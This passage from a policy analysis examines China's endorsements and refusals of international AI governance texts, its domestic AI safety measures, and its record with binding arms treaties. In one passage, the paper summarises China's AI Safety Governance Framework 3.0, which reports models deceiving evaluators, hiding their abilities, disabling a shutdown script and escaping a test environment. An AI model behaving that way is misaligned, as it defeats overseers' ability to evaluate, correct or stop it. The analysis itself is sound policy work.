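The New Delhi declaration also doesn't help us determine which explanation is right. It has none of the six features, so all six explanations correctly predict that China would endorse it. The same is true of the American UN resolution of 2024.

#### Reversing two doubtful codings

The result depends on how one reads the Blueprint. In paragraph 11, reproduced in full in REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), the endorsers encourage confidence-building measures and "the exchange of information and consultations on good practices and lessons learned". The table lists this as disclosure because confidence-building mostly works by telling other armed forces something about one's own. But the wording is mild, and the earlier Call to Action, which the table lists as having no disclosure, also covered the exchange of good practices.

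The other doubtful coding is for specific action, which the table marks as absent because the Blueprint's firmest promises are to hold more discussions and cooperate on training and expertise. Lee and RSIS both read the Blueprint as the more practical document, and a coder who agreed with them would mark specific action as present.

With both codings reversed, disclosure falls to 11 and specific action rises to 12, which puts specific action ahead. The order changes so easily because the two explanations make the same prediction for fifteen of the sixteen texts, differing only on the Blueprint. Every text that sets governments a definite task also involves some disclosure, so the record can't show which of the two Beijing dislikes.

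The Seoul ministerial statement matters almost as much. If the hosts never offered it to China, it would drop out of the count, and the disclosure and military-use explanations would tie at 11 out of 15.

The sixteen cases also amount to fewer than sixteen independent pieces of evidence, because several are closely related. Two of the votes are on autonomous weapons, two are on military AI in general, and three of the texts come from the REAIM summits. Beijing was partly repeating earlier decisions, and a ministry that has settled its position on a subject may not reconsider it each year.

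#### What the abstentions have in common

The disclosure explanation is wrong about only four texts, three of which are UN resolutions on which China abstained. Without those three, it is right about 12 out of 13. Leaving them out would unfairly favor this explanation, although there is a case for doing so because abstaining is milder than declining.

All three resolutions concern particular weapons or the systems that control them, two on autonomous weapons and one on nuclear command. China voted for the UN resolutions on military AI in general. So perhaps Beijing objects to both disclosure and shared language on specific weapons. A rule that combined these objections would get fourteen of the sixteen texts right, missing the incident channel and the Lima statement, which concerns nuclear weapons. But the rule was built to fit these sixteen cases, so its score is not evidence for it. To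 be supported, it would have to predict future votes.

### Where each explanation breaks down

#### Military use

China supported four of the ten military texts and five of the six civilian ones, so the subject does seem to make a difference. But it does not fully explain China's choices. China endorsed the Call to Action, which dealt only with military AI, and voted for the 2024 resolution on military AI three months after declining the Blueprint.

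Competition with the United States could still explain China's record if Beijing is worried about constraints rather than the topic of military AI, since the Call to Action it endorsed imposed almost none. But that is a different explanation, based on how demanding a text is. Military use also cannot explain why China did not sign the Seoul ministerial statement, which is entirely civilian.

#### Nuclear weapons

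Five of the seven texts from which China withheld support have no nuclear clause. Xi Jinping also accepted a sentence on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima, two months after his government declined the Blueprint. That sentence was narrower than the Blueprint's clause, so the two decisions are compatible. But his acceptance rules out the claim that China will not endorse any statement on AI and nuclear weapons.

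Beijing's sensitivity about nuclear texts goes beyond AI. According to the United Nations, on the day China abstained on the resolution about AI in nuclear command, it took the stronger step of voting against a resolution on a common roadmap to a world without nuclear weapons. Only Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia joined it. That resolution urges nuclear-armed states to avoid inflammatory rhetoric and to honour their existing promises not to threaten states without nuclear weapons.

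A Coruña is the hardest case for the nuclear explanation, because China declined even though the negotiators had removed the nuclear clause. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom, which all have nuclear weapons, are on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' list of endorsers. If the Pathways' reference back to the Blueprint counts as a nuclear clause, the explanation's total rises to 11, which still doesn't put it ahead. The clause could well have been enough to keep China out in Seoul, but it is a poor guide to China's decisions in general.

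#### Allied forum

China endorsed three texts from summits that American allies convened, at The Hague, Bletchley and Paris. It also abstained three times at the UN, the forum it says it prefers. The forum explanation therefore accounts for neither the endorsements nor the abstentions.

RSIS calls it misleading to argue, as some observers have, that the newer UN debates on military AI drew governments away from the REAIM summits, because the Dutch and South Korean sponsors meant the UN resolutions to bring the summits' ideas to more countries. China supported those resolutions even though the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored them. In a similar case in September 2026, Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen announced that 128 states had agreed a text by consensus at the Geneva expert talks on autonomous weapons, which the Netherlands was chairing (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on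 lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). China belongs to the convention behind those talks and evidently did not use its power to block the result.

Good relations with Beijing do not keep other countries out of allied forums. In 2026, Kenya, Pakistan and Senegal endorsed the A Coruña text and signed WAICO's founding agreement.

A weaker version of the explanation is more believable. Beijing may prefer the UN but still sign a declaration at an American ally's summit when the text requires little. This fits its signing of the Call to Action and the Bletchley and Paris declarations, as well as its refusals in Seoul and A Coruña. In this version, though, the forum only changes how demanding a text Beijing will accept, and the decision still depends on the wording.

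#### Disclosure and specific action

China declined all four summit texts or declarations that involve disclosure. The Seoul ministerial statement is the most useful of the four because little else in it could explain a refusal. It is civilian, it has no nuclear clause, and the United States endorsed it. It differs from the civilian texts China endorsed in its language on outside evaluation and risk thresholds. Unfortunately, it is also the one case in which China's refusal is an inference.

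The incident channel of September 2026 points the other way, because China agreed to both a definite step and a form of disclosure. The terms are still undefined, so the duty may be slight. China would also send its alerts privately to one government, the United States, and would get American alerts in return. Beijing may find that easier to accept than answering questions from dozens of governments.

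China does not object to transparency in every military field, either. The United Nations records that on 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on transparency and confidence-building in outer space by 173 votes to three, with one abstention. The United States voted no. China is not among the four states that opposed it or abstained, so it almost certainly voted yes. Confidence-building measures are among the additions that might have deterred China from endorsing the Blueprint, yet it apparently supported a resolution devoted to them. China has its own space treaty proposal, drafted with Russia, and may see openness in space as helping its case.

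Jin argues nearly the opposite of the specific-action explanation, that the A Coruña text was too vague to be worth signing. The complaint has some basis, since Carnegie Council (2024) noted just after the Seoul summit that governments disagree about what "responsible AI" means. But if vagueness were the reason, China should also have declined the Call to Action, the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration, all of which it endorsed. It also turned down two REAIM texts, including the most detailed one.

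#### Rival's gain

The United States changed its position on AI texts sharply in 2025, and that change is a better test of the explanations than the overall score. In three series of texts, it supported an earlier text but withheld support from a later one.

| Series | Earlier text | United States | China | Later text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons at the UN | 2023 | Voted yes | Abstained | 2025 | Voted no | Abstained |
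| Military AI at the UN | 2024 | Voted yes | Voted yes | 2025 | Voted no | Almost certainly voted yes |
| REAIM summits | 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | 2026 | Declined | Declined |

China's position stayed the same in all three. If Beijing were mainly afraid of restraining itself while the United States remained unrestrained, the American reversal on military AI should have made it more cautious. Klare reports that the United States had already opposed that resolution in committee, weeks before the final vote, so China could see the reversal coming. The explanation fits the later texts mostly because Washington withdrew from several things that China had avoided all along.

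The free-riding argument doesn't help to explain the decisions China has made. A reasonable defence of it is that none of these texts restrains anyone much, so a free-rider had little to gain. The argument may therefore matter more for a binding treaty with real limits.

### Which refusals are peculiar to China

India is a useful comparison because, like China, it has nuclear weapons and ambitions in AI, but it is on better terms with the United States. The table shows how India and the United States responded to the seven texts that China did not support.

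| Text | China | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, autonomous weapons, 2023 | Abstained | Voted no | Voted yes |
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | Declined | Unconfirmed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Very probably declined | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Declined | Declined | Endorsed |
| UN, autonomous weapons, 2025 | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained | Voted no |
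| UN, AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Abstained | Abstained | Voted no |
| Pathways to Action, 2026 | Declined | Not on the list | Declined |

India's abstention on nuclear command follows from the same evidence as China's: it is nuclear-armed and was not one of the nine opponents.

The Seoul ministerial statement is the only text here that both India and the United States clearly supported. China's most distinctive refusal therefore concerns a civilian text on evaluating advanced models, not the military text that made headlines. India gave up little by signing, since it had few if any frontier developers in 2024. The United States had more than any other country and still endorsed the statement, under the Biden administration. This pattern slightly supports the disclosure explanation, but it rests on one inferred refusal.

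India also declined to endorse the Blueprint. It was not competing with the United States for military leadership, and four months earlier it had endorsed the Seoul ministerial statement, which came from an allied forum. Rivalry with Washington and distrust of allied hosts therefore do not explain India's refusal well. Both India and China could have objected to the nuclear clause and the language on confidence-building. But they may have declined for unrelated reasons, and the press has paid much less attention to India's.

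India began with a tougher position on autonomous weapons than China, voting against the 2023 resolution while China abstained. In 2025, India neither voted against nor abstained, so it either voted yes or missed the vote, while China's position had not changed.

The United States is now less willing than China to support these texts. It withheld support in five of the coding table's seven decisions from the Paris summit onwards, and China did so in three. China supported every text that the United States did, as well as the Paris statement and the 2025 resolution on military AI. A Chinese refusal today is therefore weaker evidence of a position particular to Beijing than the same refusal was in 2024.

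In Jin's account, Washington declined to sign the A Coruña text to protect its lead in military AI, and Beijing declined because it was still catching up. If that is right, the two governments had different motives, and neither decision depended on the other.

### Votes that could separate the explanations

Two UN votes from late 2026 would help test the explanations if China's position were known. The Russian draft on AI governance is civilian, comes from the UN and requires no disclosure, so it has none of the features that five of the explanations rely on. Only the rival's gain explanation predicts that China would withhold support, because, as EconoTimes reported, the United States objected to the draft. A Chinese yes vote would be further evidence against that explanation, and an abstention would be the first real evidence for it.

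China's vote on the October 2026 resolution on autonomous weapons would test the combined rule, which predicts a third abstention. A yes vote would suggest that China abstained earlier because it objected to particular wording rather than to the subject.

The Geneva talks may provide a stronger test by 2028. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference in November gave negotiators two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord. A proposal by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating actual rules failed. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and the report does not name China among the obstructers. Because the talks work by consensus, a government with doubts can let others object, so Beijing has not yet had to reveal its position. It will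 have to if a draft includes reporting duties or inspections that Russia and the United States are prepared to accept.

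## What followed the signatures, and China's record with binding arms treaties

Of the summit texts China endorsed, only the Bletchley Declaration contains much that can be checked against later action. Under it, governments would build risk-based policies at home, developers would test powerful models, and governments would support shared research on frontier safety. China has since acted in all three areas, but most of the measures on severe risks are voluntary, and several would probably have come without the summits.

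### Risk-based policy

The main policy document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity. It sorts AI risks into classes and recommends technical and management measures for each. The committee released *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) ten months after Bletchley and has updated it every September since. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the 2025 version has finer risk classes and principles for grading risks by severity. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw in that version a growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, though its countermeasures were thin.

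TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is blunter about what models can do. It lists models that deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites reports of models disabling a shutdown script, and of others breaking out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risks. Ministers in Seoul named some of the same dangers in May 2024, in the statement China very probably declined. If Beijing objected to that statement, disagreement about these dangers is unlikely to have been the reason.

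Elsewhere in the framework, the committee makes innovation the first priority and lists foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off chips and software. It also complains that the safety mechanisms of closed models are hard for outsiders to audit. This is odd, since China's government has avoided endorsing outside evaluation, but the complaint may be aimed at the best-known closed models, which are American.

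The framework is "not mandatory" for companies, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, according to Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). A company that ignores it therefore takes some risk.

China's binding domestic AI rules mainly govern what a model may show the public, and to whom, and do little about the catastrophic misuse that worried the governments at Bletchley. Under measures issued in July 2023, developers of public chatbots and image generators must register with the government. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* counts 302 registered systems by the end of 2024 and describes registration as similar to licensing, with tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. Companies must also label AI-generated content, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* reports that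 enforcement intensified this year. Rules on AI companions, in force since July 2026, ban virtual partner services for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, said that the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for the whole life of a model. According to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Wang also wants developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, and governments to coordinate on disclosing vulnerabilities. These proposals are more open than China's record with summit texts would suggest. Until there is a draft law, it is unclear whether companies would have to disclose anything, or to whom.

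Counting Chinese "safety" rules also overstates how much China's policy overlaps with the Bletchley Declaration. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its AI policy, and that parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

### Testing by companies

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies them as industry self-regulation. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, be more open about them and support safety research.

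Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the wording of the domestic commitments very similar to that of the commitments companies had made at the AI Seoul Summit seven months earlier. Both sets include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Carnegie Endowment also reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies before that summit, but few signed. Tencent, which had not signed in Seoul, joined the domestic version, which came from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry. The companies seem to have objected less to the promises than to who was collecting the signatures, or they may have been waiting for official approval.

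This is the clearest case of a summit text shaping behaviour in China, but the Chinese government had not endorsed the text. It came from companies, at the same summit where China did not join the ministers' statement.

Whether the companies kept their word is disputed. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concludes that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was also uneven. But DeepSeek and other large companies appear to have described in July 2025 how they had carried out the domestic version. Neither set of commitments carries a penalty for noncompliance.

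State bodies have started testing as well. CAICT invited companies to register for safety evaluations in June and July 2026, and would then issue certificates and publicise the results, according to *ChinAI #351*, a newsletter of translations. That July the authorities also began building a national benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns behind it, which are quite different from bioweapons or loss of control. CAICT rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report, according to *AI Safety in China #24*.

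One Chinese developer, the government-backed research institute Shanghai AI Lab, has gone further. Its framework requires tests for extreme-risk capabilities before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from GCSP, a Geneva security centre. The Bletchley governments had this sort of testing in mind, but the lab does it voluntarily.

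### Shared research

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its leaders call it China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that its main function was to represent China abroad. The association is a network of existing universities and research centres. Some of these members test models, but the association itself did no testing and imposed no rules on developers.

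Beijing had few other ways to join the shared research promised at Bletchley. The safety institutes formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the association as an attempt to join it. The organisers had not admitted China to the joint tests, so it can hardly be faulted for missing them.

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of Bletchley, is the best example of shared work that included Chinese experts. China nominated a member of the advisory panel for the first full edition in January 2025. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Ng's participation does not show that the Chinese government accepts the findings.

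Some observers doubt that Beijing's participation is sincere. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) says that China used its AI talks with the Biden administration mainly to gather information, and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. That criticism of the talks is fair, but it applies less to CnAISDA, whose leading figures include the computer scientist and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao.

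In March 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, became chair of a new AI safety group within TC260 and suggested that countries recognise each other's test results, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Each government would then test its own companies' models without foreign inspectors, and the others would have to trust the results.

### What the signatures caused

| Measure | Date | Binding on companies? | Most likely origin |
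|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of generative AI | July 2023 | Yes | Domestic; predates Bletchley |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Sept 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No | China's own Global AI Governance Initiative |
| AI Safety Commitments | Dec 2024 | No | The companies' commitments in Seoul |
| CnAISDA | Feb 2025 | No | The safety institutes founded around and after Bletchley |
| Rules on AI companions | July 2026 | Yes | Domestic |

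The official account does not credit Bletchley for the framework. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the release notice carried by the state news agency, says the first two versions implemented the Global AI Governance Initiative, which predates Bletchley. A government would naturally prefer to cite its own text, but a domestic motive for the framework is also plausible. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates keep China's internet regulator influential while it holds back from new binding rules.

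Singer and colleagues make the best case that the summits mattered. They found that the presence of senior Chinese experts at events such as Bletchley helped make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China, and that a group of well-connected experts then built CnAISDA. On this account, being invited mattered more than signing. If China had attended Bletchley without signing the declaration, the same experts would still have gained contacts and standing, although a refusal might have made their cause harder to defend at home. China's endorsement of the Paris and New Delhi texts is not known to have led to any measure.

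The United States and Britain do little better on this test. Britain's safety institute does test models, but companies' cooperation was voluntary, and as of April 2024 three of them had reportedly not given it the pre-release access they had promised, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the evaluation process in an American executive order of June 2026 as "voluntary, contested, and incomplete", and finds that the Chinese authorities lack the specialised capacity to evaluate frontier models. California's law SB 53 does require developers to report critical safety incidents, but the state legislature that passed it was not a signatory to the Bletchley declaration.

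### China's record with binding arms treaties

If China has mostly taken voluntary steps after making voluntary promises, that may only reflect what the texts asked for. Its response to the binding treaties it was offered on older weapons is better evidence of whether it avoids binding limits.

| Treaty or proposal | China's position | Limit on its forces | Were its main rivals bound? | Inspection |
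|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Joined in 1984 | Complete ban | Yes | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Ratified in 1997 | Complete ban | Yes | Routine visits, and challenge inspections on request |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | Signed in 1996, not ratified | No test explosions | Partly | Monitoring stations now; site inspections once in force |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Not joined | Would lose all anti-personnel mines | No | Yearly reports; fact-finding visits possible |
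| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Not joined | Would lose all cluster munitions | No | Yearly reports |
| Three-way nuclear arms control | Declined | Undefined, probably a cap on warheads | Yes, if agreed | Probably extensive |

#### Biological and chemical weapons

Joining the Biological Weapons Convention put little burden on China. China denies ever having had such weapons, although American officials believe it once ran an offensive programme. The United States and the Soviet Union were already parties, and the convention has no inspectors. China has long supported adding a verification protocol, but that support has committed it to little, because the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

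The Chemical Weapons Convention required much more. China declared former production facilities and opened its chemical industry, one of the largest in the world, to international inspectors, who have since made hundreds of visits. Any party can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another country. China's negotiators worried that others would abuse this power. The final text lets the inspected state protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, through a procedure called managed access.

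China and the United States deposited their ratifications of the Chemical Weapons Convention on the same day in April 1997, and Russia followed that November. The treaty gave China something it wanted, because it obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. Still, China accepted a binding ban that allows foreign inspectors on its soil.

#### The nuclear test ban

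China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 1996. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests, against more than 1,000 by the United States and about 700 by the Soviet Union, so stopping left it with far less data for designing new warheads. However, it finished its last series of tests two months before signing.

During the negotiations, China wanted to make site inspections hard to trigger. Under the compromise, 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection.

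The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it and several have not, including China and the United States. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. China says it has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1996. In February 2026, American officials accused it of conducting a secret test in 2020, which China denied. Like the United States, China has signed the treaty without ratifying it, which has given it most of the political credit without subjecting it to inspections.

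#### Landmines and cluster munitions

China stayed out of both treaties, as did the United States, Russia and India. It defends landmines as a legitimate way to guard long land borders. Neither treaty has routine inspections, so inspection can't be China's main objection. China also isn't behind its rivals in these weapons, which are old and simple.

China has not joined the Mine Ban Convention, but it has accepted weaker limits on mines. In 1998 it ratified a CCW protocol that requires anti-personnel mines to be detectable and, outside marked areas, to destroy themselves. It used an option to delay some of these requirements for nine years. China has also voted for the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the Mine Ban Convention. Its yes votes on military AI are therefore weak evidence of whether it would join a treaty on the subject.

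#### Three-way nuclear arms control

In 2019 and 2020, the first Trump administration pressed China to join the United States and Russia in a new nuclear agreement. Fu Cong, then China's top arms control official, replied that China would be happy to take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. At the time, China had about 300 warheads, while the United States and Russia had roughly 6,000 each.

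Independent estimates put China's arsenal at about 600 nuclear warheads by 2025. China again refused to join negotiations when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In Shenzhen that November, it promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but this does not commit it to any limit.

### Binding form, being behind, or inspection

The strongest evidence that China objects to binding limits as such is that it has not ratified the test ban, has stayed out of two humanitarian treaties, has refused nuclear talks, and has accepted no international limit on its AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, calls its willingness to "make and abide by robust international commitments on AI safety" low. But binding form alone does not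 seem to be the obstacle, since China has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is as binding as any arms treaty. It has also ratified the WAICO agreement, although that agreement places few duties on members.

The case that China rejects limits while it is behind rests mainly on Fu's reply. A freeze at existing numbers would have made China's inferiority permanent. Beijing reacted similarly in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed slowing frontier AI development worldwide. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering". The ministry's spokesperson also called for stronger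 safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", under a framework agreed by all countries (Free Press Journal, *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework Amid Rising Concerns*, 2026).

Amodei's proposal is weak evidence, because it came from a company and Trump also opposed slowing down. China has shown that it will hold back its own developers when it makes the decision itself. In July 2026, the consultant Kendra Schaefer noted in *Trivium China Weekly Recap* Beijing's tighter regulations and "willingness to slow model releases". The test ban is a better counterexample, since China stopped testing when it was far behind.

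Reluctance to be inspected best explains why China showed no interest in exploring an equal ceiling at the New START level, though nobody formally offered it one. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. China would not have had to give up any weapons under that limit, so its main burden would have been counting rules and site visits. A small arsenal survives partly because an enemy does not know where everything is, and inspectors would reduce that uncertainty. Inspection is therefore riskier for a country that is behind, and the nuclear record can't separate China's reluctance to be inspected from its reluctance to accept limits while behind.

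China's response to AI agreements might reveal whether it is more concerned about catching up or about outside inspection. A country that is behind loses most from a freeze, but it could gain from mutual disclosure because the leader has more to reveal. If China is concerned about catching up, it should refuse pauses but be fairly relaxed about sharing test results. If it is concerned about inspection, it should resist evaluation even when evaluation wouldn't slow its developers. China very probably declined the Seoul ministerial statement, which involved evaluation but no pause, so inspection looks like the likelier obstacle.

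China may have accepted inspections under the chemical treaty because its main rivals were bound too, the inspectors had a defined task, and it could shield unrelated secrets. The weapons it gave up were also of limited military use to a nuclear power. Advanced AI is worth far more to Beijing than those weapons were, so an AI treaty would be harder to accept even with the same protections.
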